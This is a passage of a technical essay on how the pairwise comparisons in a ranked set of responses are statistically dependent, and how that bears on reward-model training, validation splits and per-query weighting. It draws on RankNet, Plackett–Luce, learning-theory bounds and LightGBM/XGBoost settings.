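Burges and colleagues let each of RankNet's training pairs have a target probability instead of a label. A developer can't choose these probabilities freely, because some combinations don't fit any set of scores. Burges and colleagues proved that if the items are lined up in any order and the developer chooses a probability for each pair of neighbors, those probabilities determine all the others under the model. For nine items, eight probabilities determine the other 28.

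The proof relies on the fact, explained earlier, that log odds add up along a chain. Every route from A to C gives the same answer, because the scores of the items in between cancel. If A beats B with probability $p$ and B beats C with probability $q$, then

$$P(A \succ C) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}.$$

Two probabilities of 0.6 give 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, as in the earlier example. The probability keeps growing along a longer chain. If every item beats its next neighbor with probability 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1 at each step. The first of nine items then beats the last with odds of $1.5^8$ to 1, a probability of 0.96.

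The theorem describes the Bradley–Terry model, which real preferences don't always fit. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests for circular preferences and finds substantial intransitivity in real data. If people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, judging A against C separately gives information that the other two comparisons lack. A labeler who ranks all three can't express such a preference, so in a ranking the third comparison is still redundant.

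### Counting bits

A ranking gives an order rather than probabilities, so its information has to be measured differently, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A strict ranking of $K$ responses picks one of $K!$ possible orders, so it carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so ranking them gives at most 4.6 bits, while their six pairwise comparisons could give 6 bits if they were independent. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so ranking them gives at most 18.5 bits, compared with 36 for independent comparisons of the same pairs.

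Suppose a ranking covers three responses, A, B and C, and all six orders are equally likely. Learning that A beats B gives one bit of information. A then has a two-thirds chance of beating C, so comparing A and C gives only 0.92 bits on average. If A beats C, either of B and C is equally likely to beat the other, so comparing them gives another bit. If C beats A, it must also beat B, so comparing B and C gives no more information. That last comparison is therefore worth 0.67 bits on average, and the three comparisons together give $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits, rather than 3.

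The $K-1$ comparisons between neighbors in the ranking imply all the others. With four responses, for example, A over B, B over C and C over D imply the other three comparisons. But the answers to the three neighbor comparisons carry at most 3 bits, while the ranking carries up to 4.6. The rest of the information is in knowing which responses are neighbors, and only someone who has seen the ranking knows that.

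These figures measure how much a ranking reveals about the labeler's order, not about the quality of the responses. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and labelers judged them independently, each labeler would agree with the majority about 84% of the time. One label would then give only about 0.36 bits of information about the majority view.

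### One mistake, eight wrong labels

Suppose a labeler ranks nine responses correctly, except that they put the worst one first because its confident tone hid an error. This mistake makes eight of the 36 comparison labels wrong, or 22%.

Eight wrong labels scattered at random would probably do less harm, because many of them would contradict correct ones. If A over B and B over C are correct, then reversing A over C creates a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce, and the correct labels counteract the wrong one. The misplaced response, however, wins all eight of its comparisons, as an excellent response would, so the ranking contains no contradiction that could reveal the mistake. When all scores are equal, its λ under the summed loss is −4 rather than the +4 that the correct ranking would give, so training raises its score instead of lowering it.

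The number of wrong labels also varies more from one data set to another when errors come in clusters. If labelers make this mistake in one ranking out of ten, 1,000 rankings contain 800 wrong labels on average. The standard deviation of that count is about 76 because the errors come eight at a time, compared with about 28 for independent errors at the same rate.

### Effective sample size

Statisticians often describe the cost of such clustering by asking how many independent observations would be equally informative. Take $n$ observations, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let every two of them have correlation $\rho$. Their mean has variance

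$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.3, 36 comparisons are worth 36/11.5, or about 3.1 independent ones. Six are already worth 2.4, and the effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$, which is 3.3 here, so adding more comparisons from the same ranking barely helps.

The difference matters when a developer measures a reward model's accuracy. Suppose the model gets 70% of the comparisons right on 1,000 held-out rankings of nine responses. Treating all 36,000 comparisons as independent gives a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. If the model's successes and failures within a ranking have a correlation of 0.3, the correct figure is 0.82 points. A developer who used the smaller figure could easily mistake chance variation for an improvement. Estimating the standard error by resampling whole prompts,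 rather than single comparisons, accounts for the correlation without having to know its size.

The correlation between comparisons from the same ranking would also make gradients noisier. A batch of 64 rankings of nine responses has 2,304 comparisons, but its average gradient would be about as noisy as one computed from 200 comparisons, each on a different prompt.

The 0.3 figure is only an illustration, and real correlations vary from pair to pair. Two comparisons that share a response are usually more closely related than two that share only the prompt and the labeler. The 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine responses form 630 pairs, only 252 of which share a response. Correlations can also be negative, as between "A over B" and "B over C".

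### Why the fitted scores need not be biased

Correlated comparisons make the fitted scores less certain than the same number of independent comparisons would, but they don't necessarily bias the scores. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) analyzes a standard model of how people produce rankings. In this model, the labeler chooses an item as best with probability proportional to its strength $\gamma = e^s$, then chooses from the remaining items in the same way until none are left.

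With three responses, A can end up above C in two ways. Either the labeler picks A first, or the labeler picks B first and then prefers A to C. Adding the two probabilities gives

$$\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_B+\gamma_C} + \frac{\gamma_B}{\gamma_A+\gamma_B+\gamma_C}\cdot\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_C} = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_C}.$$

B's strength no longer appears in the result, which is the Bradley–Terry probability. The same is true for any number of responses, so under Plackett–Luce each comparison taken on its own from a ranking follows Bradley–Terry.

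Minimizing the all-pairs loss maximizes the product of these probabilities, as if the comparisons were independent. Each probability is correct, but their product isn't the probability of the ranking. If three responses are equally good, each ranking has a probability of 1/6, but the product of its three pair probabilities is 1/8. The products for all six rankings add up to only 3/4, because treating the comparisons as independent assigns the other 1/4 to the circular outcomes described earlier.

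Statisticians call such a product of correct parts a composite likelihood. It leads to the right scores because the expected gradient of each comparison is zero at the true scores. Expected values add even when the terms are related, so the expected gradient of the whole group is zero too. Han and Xu showed that the fitted scores make each item's average rank equal its expected value under the model. They also proved that the scores converge to the true ones as the data grow, provided the rankings connect the items well enough.

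Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied InstructGPT's all-pairs loss directly and reached a similar conclusion. They assumed the true score is a weighted sum of known features, as if the developer trained only the last layer of the network. InstructGPT's developers trained the rest of the network too, so the proof doesn't fully cover their case.

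### The cost of ignoring dependence

Fitting all pairs as if they were independent wastes some of the information in a ranking. Zhu and colleagues ran simulations with four and nine responses, comparing the all-pairs loss with a loss based on the probability of the whole ranking. The estimates from both losses converged to the true parameters. The whole-ranking loss gave smaller errors, and its advantage was larger with nine responses.

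Han and Xu's simulations suggest that splitting a ranking into pairs loses a modest amount of information, while keeping only the top choice loses much more. They ranked items in sets of three to six, with between 200 and 1,000 items in total. With 200 items, a fitted score had a standard deviation of 0.131 using all pairs and 0.124 using the full ranking probability. Across their sample sizes, the all-pairs method would need about 11% to 14% more rankings to be equally precise. Using only the labeler's first choice in each set gave a standard deviation of 0.220, so that method would need about three times as many rankings to match the full method.

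The error bars suffer more than the scores. When all items are equally good, Han and Xu's formula gives a variance $(K+1)/3$ times as large as the one a statistician would calculate by treating the comparisons as independent. This factor comes from the structure of rankings alone, without any mistakes by the labeler. A beats both B and C in a third of random rankings, loses to both in a third, and beats one of them in the rest. The results of A against B and A against C therefore have a correlation of 1/3, and A's $K-1$ comparisons are worth

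$$\frac{K-1}{1 + (K-2)/3} = \frac{3(K-1)}{K+1}$$

independent ones. This is 1.8 for a ranking of four and 2.4 for a ranking of nine. However many rivals a response has in one ranking, its comparisons are never worth more than three independent ones for estimating its score.

A 95% confidence interval computed without correcting for this dependence would contain the true score only about 87% of the time for rankings of four items and 72% for rankings of nine. With the corrected formula, the intervals in Han and Xu's simulations contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The correction is practical for long rankings because it requires only the probabilities for sets of two and three items. Han and Xu used it to rate 2,814 Hong Kong racehorses from 6,328 races with up to 14 horses each. Computing the uncertainty of the full-ranking method would have taken too long on these data.

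Another option is to model the dependence explicitly. Cattelan (2012) reviewed such models in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, found them more realistic but numerically difficult to use, and explored composite likelihood as a practical way to fit them.

### When splitting a ranking does cause bias

The result depends on using every pair from a complete ranking. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) reports that splitting a complete ranking into pairs performs about as well as using the whole ranking, but splitting a partial ranking can give scores that stay wrong however much data there is. Khetan and Oh (2016) showed in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* how to correct this by giving the pairs unequal weights.

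Training only on neighbors in a ranking biases the fitted strengths, although the RankNet theorem seems to support it. Suppose A has strength 3 and B and C each have strength 1, so A should beat C three times in four. A and C are neighbors only when B comes first or last. Under Plackett–Luce, A is directly above C in 45% of rankings and directly below it in 20%, so A wins only 69% of the A–C comparisons kept for training. With unlimited data, the fitted strength of A would be 2.25 instead of 3. The theorem applies to probabilities for pairs chosen in advance, but here the choice of pairs depends on the labeler's ranking.

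InstructGPT's developers dropped tied pairs, so which comparisons remain also depends on the labeler's judgment. If labelers declare a tie when two responses seem close, the remaining comparisons are more clear-cut, and the fitted scores may be too far apart. The size of this effect in InstructGPT's data is unknown.

Mistakes that labelers repeat across many prompts are a separate problem. If labelers consistently overrate long answers, a scorer will learn to overrate them too, even if every comparison comes from a different person.

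Grouping doesn't change how much independent evidence the comparisons contain. As long as every comparison has the same weight, grouped and shuffled training minimize the same loss and so maximize the same composite likelihood. The comparisons from one ranking are still dependent and still contain the labeler's mistakes, whether they are scattered over an epoch or put in one update.

### What learning theory counts

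Learning theory bounds how much worse a scorer can do on new data than on its training data. For independent examples, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Pairs that share items are not independent, so researchers had to work out what number to use in place of the number of pairs.

Usunier, Amini and Gallinari, in *Generalization error bounds for classifiers trained with interdependent data* (2005), started from $n$ independent items that generate $N$ comparisons. They sorted the comparisons into sets in which no two comparisons share an item, so that the comparisons within each set are independent. Let $\chi$ be the smallest number of sets needed, where a comparison may also be divided fractionally among several sets. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every scorer under consideration satisfies

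$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + R + \sqrt{\frac{\chi \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The term $R$ measures how easily the scorers can fit random labels, and for common types of scorer it also shrinks as $\sqrt{N/\chi}$ grows. The bound's effective sample size is therefore $N/\chi$ instead of $N$.

If each item is a player and each comparison is a game, $\chi$ is the number of rounds needed for a round-robin tournament. Four players need three rounds of two games each, so the six games count as two. Nine players need nine rounds of four games each, because one player sits out each round, so the 36 games count as four. In general, all the comparisons among $K$ items count as $K/2$, rounded down. If items are only labeled relevant or irrelevant, and each comparison pairs one of each, the comparisons count as the size of the smaller class. A query with three relevant and 100 irrelevant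 documents has 300 comparisons, which count as three.

The reduction is large when groups are very large. The BERT-based scorer of chatbot conversations described earlier could draw on about 6.5 million pairs from 3,608 conversations. If the conversations are independent, those pairs count as 1,804 in this bound.

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (2008), studied a learner that chooses the ranking rule with the fewest errors over all pairs of $n$ independent items. They compared its error on new pairs with that of the best rule available to it, and showed that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the difference is at most

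$$4\,E[R_n] + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n-1}},$$

where $R_n$ again measures how easily the rules fit random labels. The number of items governs this bound, even though the learner uses $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Clémençon and colleagues pointed out that the same bound would hold for a learner that split the items into two halves and compared each item in one half with a single item in the other. The basic theory therefore gives no credit for the additional pairs.

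The additional pairs are still useful, because the average over all pairs has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate of the error rate. Clémençon and colleagues used this to prove that, under certain conditions on the noise in the data, the learner's error falls faster than the basic bound suggests. They split the estimate into an average of one independent term per item and a remainder that depends on the pairs, and showed that the remainder is negligible. The improved result therefore still depends on the number of items, but including all the pairs makes better use of each item.

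The table compares ways of counting the evidence in one ranking. The fourth column divides the number of comparisons by $(K+1)/3$, the variance factor for equally good responses.

| Items ranked | Comparisons | Maximum information in bits | Worth in independent comparisons for fitting scores | Count in Usunier and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 10.8 | 4 |
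| 26 | 325 | 88.4 | 36.1 | 13 |

The numbers differ because they measure different things, but all of them grow far more slowly than the number of comparisons. They also overstate the independent evidence for reward models, because they leave out the prompt and the labeler that all the responses share. If the shared prompt and labeler make every two comparisons in a ranking dependent, each comparison needs its own set, and the whole ranking counts as one example in Usunier and colleagues' bound, much as it does in bounds that treat the query as the unit of data.

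None of these bounds depends on the order in which a program processes the comparisons. They support Ouyang and colleagues' view that comparisons from one ranking are less informative than the same number of independent comparisons, but not the idea that grouping them makes a scorer generalize better.

### Keeping prompts whole when splitting the data

The overlap causes problems in practice when a developer randomly splits the comparisons into training and validation data. If A over B and B over C are in the training data and A over C is in the validation data, the model can get the validation comparison right by memorizing the three responses.

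If a developer holds out a random 10% of the comparisons from rankings of nine responses, the remaining comparisons logically determine about 73% of those held out. For rankings of four, they determine about 43%. Most of the other held-out comparisons are between neighbors in the ranking, whose order no chain of other comparisons can determine.

The labeler's mistakes also leak. If the labeler wrongly put the worst response first, some of the eight reversed comparisons will probably be in the training data and others in the validation data. A model that has memorized the mistake will score better on validation than one that correctly gives the response a low score. The validation loss could keep improving while the model gets worse at judging new responses, so the developer would miss the overfitting that validation should detect.

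Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrected a leak of this kind in an earlier version of the paper. Kirin trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal values, to tell which of two replies a person had preferred. The earlier version reported 84.5% accuracy, but it had tested the probe on examples derived from the same pairs as its training examples. When Kirin kept each pair entirely in either the training or the test data, accuracy was 61.5%. The leak had the opposite effect on another probe, which judged single replies. It appeared to score 21.75%, far worse than chance, but reached 54.9% after the correction. Each of these examples came from a single pair of replies, and a random split has many more opportunities to leak when the comparisons come from a ranking of nine.

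The remedy is to divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets before generating the comparisons. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) describes assigning patients to splits before forming any pairs or triplets of medical images, and comparing images from two patients only if both were in the same split. RankNet's developers likewise divided their data by query, using two-thirds of the queries for training and a sixth each for validation and testing.

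Keeping each prompt's comparisons together may not be enough if the same customer sends many similar prompts. InstructGPT's developers therefore split their data by customer. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt and used at most 200 prompts from each customer.

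## Should every query or prompt count equally?

Limiting the number of prompts per customer, as InstructGPT's developers did, doesn't stop a single prompt with many responses from dominating the others. When the losses are summed, a ranking of nine responses (36 comparisons) gets six times the weight of a ranking of four (6 comparisons). The λs are almost as uneven, since their absolute values add up to 20 for the nine responses and 4 for the four when all scores are equal.

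Averaging within each prompt removes this imbalance. It divides the two totals by 6 and 36, which leaves 0.67 and 0.56. It also limits how hard one prompt can pull on the score of a single item. Each item appears in $K-1$ comparisons and every push is less than 1, so under the sum an item's λ can be almost as large as $K-1$. Under the average, the limit is

$$\frac{K-1}{K(K-1)/2} = \frac{2}{K}.$$

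Averaging lowers the limit from 3 to 0.5 for a ranking of four and from 8 to 0.22 for a ranking of nine. If a labeler puts the worst of nine responses first, the mistake therefore does much less damage than it would without averaging, but mistakes in short rankings do relatively more. A prompt with only two responses puts its whole weight on one comparison, which counts as much as all 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine combined.

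### Weighting search queries

Group sizes vary far more in search, where researchers proposed equal weights long before InstructGPT. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2006) argued in *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval* that existing methods, including RankNet, produce models biased toward queries with many relevant documents. They modified Ranking SVM, which scores a document by multiplying each of its features by a learned number and adding the results. The loss on a comparison is zero if the better document's score is at least 1 higher, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Training also uses regularization, penalizing large parameters to discourage overfitting.

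Cao and colleagues multiplied the loss on every comparison from query $q$ by

$$\mu_q = \frac{\max_j n_j}{n_q},$$

where $n_q$ is the number of comparisons from that query and the maximum is over all training queries. For the two rankings above, $\mu$ is 6 for the four responses and 1 for the nine, so each ranking has a total weight of 36. Apart from this common factor of 36, the result is the same as averaging within each prompt. The common factor still matters here, because multiplying all the losses by a constant makes the penalty on large parameters relatively weaker.

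Cao and colleagues illustrated the bias with two queries from OHSUMED, a medical collection with 106 queries and 16,140 relevance judgments. They reduced the documents' features to two dimensions, then trained Ranking SVM on query 12, on query 50 and on both together. The combined model was close to the one for query 50, which has more relevant documents and therefore more comparisons. An example with two queries and two dimensions can't show how much the bias affects ranking quality, but they reported the same tendency across the collection. The number of comparisons per query varied so much that no range of 1,000 comparisons contained more than 18 queries.

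The full method also weighted mistakes between two rating levels by how much swapping documents from those levels lowered NDCG at the top position, on average. On OHSUMED, it beat Ranking SVM on every measure, and a sign test on NDCG at the top position gave a p-value of 0.039. That test can't separate the effect of equal query weights from that of the rating-level weights.

A variant with only the query weights comes closer to isolating their effect. It also did better than Ranking SVM on OHSUMED, though Cao and colleagues showed the accuracies only in a bar chart and didn't test this difference for significance. On data from a commercial search engine, with 1,109 training queries and 1,089 test queries, the query weights alone helped little, and the rating-level weights helped more.

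Cao and colleagues attributed the weak result on web data to most of these queries having fewer than 100 comparisons. This explanation is incomplete because the imbalance depends on the ratio of comparisons between queries, and a query with 95 comparisons still outweighs one with 5 by 19 to 1. The number of queries may also matter. With four-fold cross-validation, each OHSUMED model trained on about 80 queries, so one large query could have much more influence than it would in a model trained on 1,109 queries.

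As well as balancing queries, the variant gives almost all the data more weight relative to the regularization penalty than Ranking SVM does, because $\mu_q$ is never less than 1. Cao and colleagues described tuning two older baselines but did not mention tuning the strength of this penalty, so part of the gain on OHSUMED could come from weaker regularization.

### Removing one query

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Query-Level Stability and Generalization in Learning to Rank*, gave a theoretical reason for equal weights. People judge a search engine by its average quality over queries, so they argued that training should minimize the average loss over queries too. For $N$ queries, where query $i$ has $n_i$ comparisons with losses $\ell_{ij}$, this average is

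$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell_{ij}.$$

They called it the empirical query-level risk. Its counterpart $R$, the expected query-level risk, is the expected loss on a random comparison from a random new query. Ranking SVM instead minimizes the average loss over all comparisons, which equals the empirical query-level risk only if every query has the same number of comparisons.

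To bound the gap between $R$ and $\hat R$, Lan and colleagues asked how much a trained model changes if one query and all its comparisons disappear from the training data. An algorithm has stability coefficient $\tau$ if the loss on any possible comparison changes by at most $\tau$, whichever query is removed. If no loss exceeds $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R \le \hat R + 2\tau + (4N\tau + B)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

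The bound is useful only if $\tau$ falls as the number of queries grows. Lan and colleagues derived these coefficients for Ranking SVM and for a version that averages within each query:

| Method | Stability coefficient $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Ranking SVM | $\dfrac{4\kappa^2}{\beta N}\cdot\dfrac{\max_i n_i}{\bar n}$ |
| Averaged within each query | $\dfrac{4\kappa^2}{\beta N}$ |

Here $\kappa$ is the greatest possible length of a document's feature vector, $\beta$ is the strength of the regularization penalty, and $\bar n$ is the mean number of comparisons per query.

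Ranking SVM has the extra factor because removing query $i$ removes a fraction $n_i/(N\bar n)$ of the terms in the loss, while under equal weights it always removes $1/N$. If half the prompts have four responses and half have nine, the mean is 21 comparisons per prompt and the largest group has 36, so the factor is 36/21, or about 1.7. The main term of the bound is proportional to this factor and to $1/\sqrt N$, so matching the equally weighted version could take up to 2.9 times as many prompts.

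When each prompt has four to nine responses, the factor can't exceed 6. In search it can be much larger, because a query with 900 documents has about 80 times as many pairs as one with 100. If one query supplies nearly all the comparisons, the factor approaches $N$, so the coefficient stops falling as the number of queries grows and the bound is useless.

With equal weights, $N\tau$ is constant and the whole gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. The number of comparisons doesn't appear in the bound. Collecting four times as many queries halves the main term, but adding documents to existing queries doesn't change it.

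These results are upper bounds for the worst case. The coefficient for Ranking SVM reflects the largest query, even though removing one of the short rankings in the example would change the model less under Ranking SVM than under equal weights. The coefficients rely on a convex loss and a regularization penalty. The pairwise logistic loss is convex in the scores, so a similar argument should work for a linear scorer with this loss, but not for a neural network such as a reward model.

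### Measuring the difference

Lan and colleagues tested the theory on 1,200 queries from a search engine, each with hundreds of rated documents. They used 200 queries for training, 500 for choosing the regularization strength and 500 for testing. After training both methods on all 200 queries, they deleted one query at random and retrained, repeating this 30 times. Each time they recorded the largest change in loss on any test comparison.

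| | Ranking SVM | Averaged within each query |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the largest changes | 1.23 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | 4.53 | 0.27 |
| Mean average precision on test queries | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Mean average precision measures ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking SVM changed more in all 30 trials, by a factor of at least 2.4.

This comparison separates the effect of query weights from that of rating-level weights, because the averaged method treats all rating levels alike. Training order doesn't explain the difference either. Each objective has a single minimum, so a program that trains until it reaches that minimum gets the same result whether it processes a query's comparisons together or scattered. The better ranking therefore comes from the query weights or from the regularization, which Lan and colleagues tuned separately for each method.

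The tenfold difference in stability is harder to interpret because stronger regularization makes any model more stable, and the paper doesn't report which strengths were chosen in tuning. The gain of 0.02 in average precision comes from a single split of the data, without a significance test. It is still the clearest evidence that weighting groups equally can improve a scorer when group sizes vary widely.

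Lan and colleagues assumed that the comparisons within each query are independent draws. Using all the pairs from one ranking violates this assumption because the pairs share items. The bound probably still holds, since the proof removes and replaces whole queries and needs only the queries to be independent. The assumption matters more for how accurately a query's average loss reflects that query.

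### The case for giving longer rankings more weight

A longer ranking contains more evidence, which equal weights don't reflect. By the measures in the previous section, a ranking of nine responses carries two to four times as much information as a ranking of four, so a six-to-one weighting overstates the difference.

Statistical work on rankings suggests a weighting between equal weight per query and equal weight per pair. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) studies how accurately one can estimate the scores of a fixed list of items when many users each rank some of them. It gives each pair from a ranking of $K$ items a weight of $1/(K-1)$. Each item belongs to $K-1$ pairs, so the weights of its pairs add up to 1 in each ranking. The paper's lower limit on the error depends on the number of items ranked, summed over all rankings. Nine rankings of four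 items and four rankings of nine items both contain 36 ranked items, so the limit is the same for both.

Khetan and Oh derived weights for the comparisons themselves. In a complete ranking of $K$ items, a comparison whose winner is in position $p$ gets weight $1/(K-p)$. With nine items, the top item wins eight comparisons with weight 1/8 each, and the second wins seven with weight 1/7 each. The comparisons from each of the labeler's $K-1$ successive choices in the Plackett–Luce model therefore have a total weight of 1.

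The table compares these weights for rankings of four and nine.

| Method | Weight of one comparison | Total, $K=4$ | Total, $K=9$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per comparison | 1 | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| Equal per choice (Khetan and Oh) | $1/(K-p)$ | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Equal per item (Hajek and colleagues) | $1/(K-1)$ | 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Equal per prompt | $2/(K(K-1))$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Equal weight per item is convenient for training because it keeps each item's λ at most 1 in magnitude, however long the ranking. Equal weight per prompt lets an item's score move further in a short ranking than in a long one.

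Khetan and Oh simulated users ranking their top choices from sets of 128 items. Khetan and Oh's weights matched the accuracy of a method based on the full ranking probability, while weighting every comparison equally was less accurate. Because all the sets were the same size, the result supports unequal weights within a ranking more than any particular balance between long and short rankings.

Their setting also differs from reward modeling in that many users rank the same items, so every ranking helps estimate the same scores. In reward modeling, each response usually appears in only one ranking, and the model has to generalize to new prompts. Five more responses to a prompt already in the training data may therefore improve the model less than a new prompt would.

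How much weight the longer ranking should get depends on the correlation $\rho$ between comparisons within a prompt. If each prompt provides a noisy estimate of the same quantity, the most precise combination weights each estimate by its effective sample size from the previous section. The ranking of nine should then count six times as much as the ranking of four if $\rho$ is 0, twice as much if it is 0.1, and the same if it is 1. Equal weight per item is right when $\rho$ is about 0.08. At 0.3, the value used earlier as an illustration, the ranking of nine should count only 1.3 times as much, so equal weight per prompt is close to ideal.

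This calculation applies if the number of responses doesn't depend on the prompt's content. In that case, the choice of weights affects only the precision of the result. But suppose a developer collects nine responses to every coding prompt and four to every request for a poem. Adding up the losses would then train the scorer mostly on code, and more data collected the same way wouldn't correct this. Search data inherently has this problem, because broad queries have more relevant documents than narrow ones.

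The weight given to each query or prompt should depend on the scorer's purpose. Search engineers usually average a quality measure over queries, which favors equal weight per query. A developer who reports a reward model's accuracy over all held-out comparisons gives each ranking of nine responses six times the weight of a ranking of four. A model trained with equal weight per prompt could score lower on that measure even if it ranks responses more accurately on the average prompt.

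### Domination and overfitting

Lambert's textbook account of InstructGPT combines two problems. It attributes overfitting to correlated comparisons and presents weighting as a remedy, but its reason for weighting is that prompts with more responses would otherwise contribute more to the total loss.

Averaging keeps prompts with long rankings from dominating training, but unequal weights don't explain overfitting within a single pass. A developer who weighted prompts equally but shuffled their comparisons would still train on the same responses in many separate updates. Putting a prompt's comparisons in one batch and summing their losses would prevent those repeated updates, but prompts with long rankings would still dominate.

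Unequal weights could make overfitting somewhat worse, because they reduce the variety of prompts that the model effectively learns from. A standard formula for the effective number of weighted observations is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_x W_x\right)^2}{\sum_x W_x^2},$$

where $W_x$ is the total weight of prompt $x$. For 1,000 prompts, half with four responses and half with nine, adding up the losses gives an effective number of 662. Equal weight per item gives 871, and equal weight per prompt gives the full 1,000. Losing a third of the prompts in this sense could raise the validation loss, but it would be a modest effect next to a model that overfits in a single pass. The formula also overstates the loss, because it gives no credit for the additional information in longer rankings.

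### Options in ranking software

LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used programs for learning to rank, both offer ways to limit the influence of long queries. They build a scorer from many decision trees, adding one tree at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. *The ranking objective* (2021), a guide to LightGBM's source code, describes how the program computes λs one query at a time and fits the next tree only after it has the λs for all items. The order of the comparisons therefore doesn't affect the tree, but the weight of each query still does.

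LightGBM's `lambdarank_norm` setting is on by default. The documentation describes it as normalizing the λs for different queries to improve performance on unbalanced data. Turning it off restores the original LambdaRank. *The ranking objective* explains that the setting helps keep a very long query full of irrelevant items from building up an unfair amount of gradient. The documentation gives no formula, so we can't assume the setting makes all queries count exactly equally.

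Another LightGBM setting reduces the imbalance before any normalization. By default, the program uses only pairs that include at least one of the current model's 30 highest-scored documents. A query with 1,000 documents and no ties then contributes 29,535 pairs instead of 499,500. That is about 90 times as many as a query with 26 documents and 325 pairs, down from about 1,500 times as many.

XGBoost can avoid quadratic growth by sampling. According to its *Learning to Rank* guide, the `mean` method draws a fixed number of pairs for each document. If that number is 3, a query with four documents gives up to 12 pairs and one with nine gives up to 27. Since version 3.0, according to XGBoost's list of parameters, normalization for this method divides by the number of pairs drawn per document. The two queries then have total weights of about 4 and 9, the same balance as equal weight per item.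 The default method, `topk`, concentrates on the $k$ documents that the model currently ranks highest. It produces roughly $k$ pairs per document in the query, so for long lists its pair count also grows in proportion to the list's length.

Splitting a query's documents among several computers changes its weight too. If two computers each get half of a query's 1,000 documents, only about half of its pairs remain. XGBoost's developers consider this acceptable when it affects a few queries, but warn that splitting every query across many computers would be disastrous for the results.

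XGBoost also has a similarly named option, `lambdarank_score_normalization`, which instead reduces the influence of pairs whose scores are already far apart, whichever query they come from. XGBoost's developers recommend it to prevent overfitting but caution that both kinds of normalization can sometimes stall training. Users can switch off either one.

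## What are the alternatives to training on all pairs as a group?

Shuffled training repeats responses because each one belongs to several comparisons, so a developer could also avoid the repetition by training on fewer comparisons. This discards some of the labeler's work, and some ways of choosing which comparisons to keep bias the scores. Another option is to train on the probability of the whole ranking instead of splitting it into pairs.

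### Six ways to use one ranking

The table compares six methods for four responses ranked A, B, C, D with no ties. A pass means running the network forward and then backward on one response. The pass counts assume that the program stores node values between the forward and backward runs, and that shuffled comparisons from the same prompt are in different batches.

| Method | Passes | Updates per response | Comparisons left out | Loss terms per prompt |
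|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, grouped | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6, or the equivalent of 1 after averaging |
| All pairs, shuffled | 12 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| One random pair | 2 | 1 for two responses, 0 for the others | 5 | 1 |
| Disjoint pairs, such as A–C and B–D | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Best against worst (A–D) | 2 | 1 for A and D, 0 for B and C | 5 | 1 |
| Plackett–Luce loss on the whole ranking | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

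The values in the last column determine each prompt's weight when rankings differ in length. A ranking of nine items counts as much as a ranking of four under averaging, one random pair, or best against worst. It counts twice as much with disjoint pairs, 2.7 times as much with the Plackett–Luce loss, and six times as much in shuffled training.

Training on one random pair from each prompt gives the same gradient on average as averaging the loss over all pairs, because every pair is equally likely to be chosen. The gradient is noisier, though, and most of the effort of ranking the responses is wasted. With nine responses, this method ignores 35 of the 36 comparisons and never scores seven of the responses.

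Disjoint pairs use each response once, leaving one out if the number is odd. With four responses, the two comparisons are independent apart from the shared prompt and labeler, so they are worth two independent comparisons. By the measure used earlier, all six comparisons together are worth 3.6 if the responses are equally good. For nine responses, the disjoint pairs are worth 4 and the full set 10.8. But because the disjoint pairs share no responses, the developer can shuffle them freely without training on any response twice in an epoch, although the prompt still recurs. Changing the pairing each epoch would cover all six comparisons among four responses in three epochs.

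Keeping only the best and worst responses gives the clearest labels, since a labeler is less likely to confuse these two than two neighbors in the middle of the ranking. But it exaggerates the differences between scores. For example, if responses A, B and C have strengths 3, 1 and 1, A should beat C three times in four. If the labeler follows the Plackett–Luce model, A comes first and C last in 30% of rankings, while C comes first and A last in only 5%. A therefore wins six of every seven A–C comparisons that the developer keeps, and with unlimited data its fitted strength would be 6 instead of 3. Training only on neighbors in the ranking understates the differences, and would give A a strength of 2.25 in the same example.

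### Leaving out pairs to prevent overfitting

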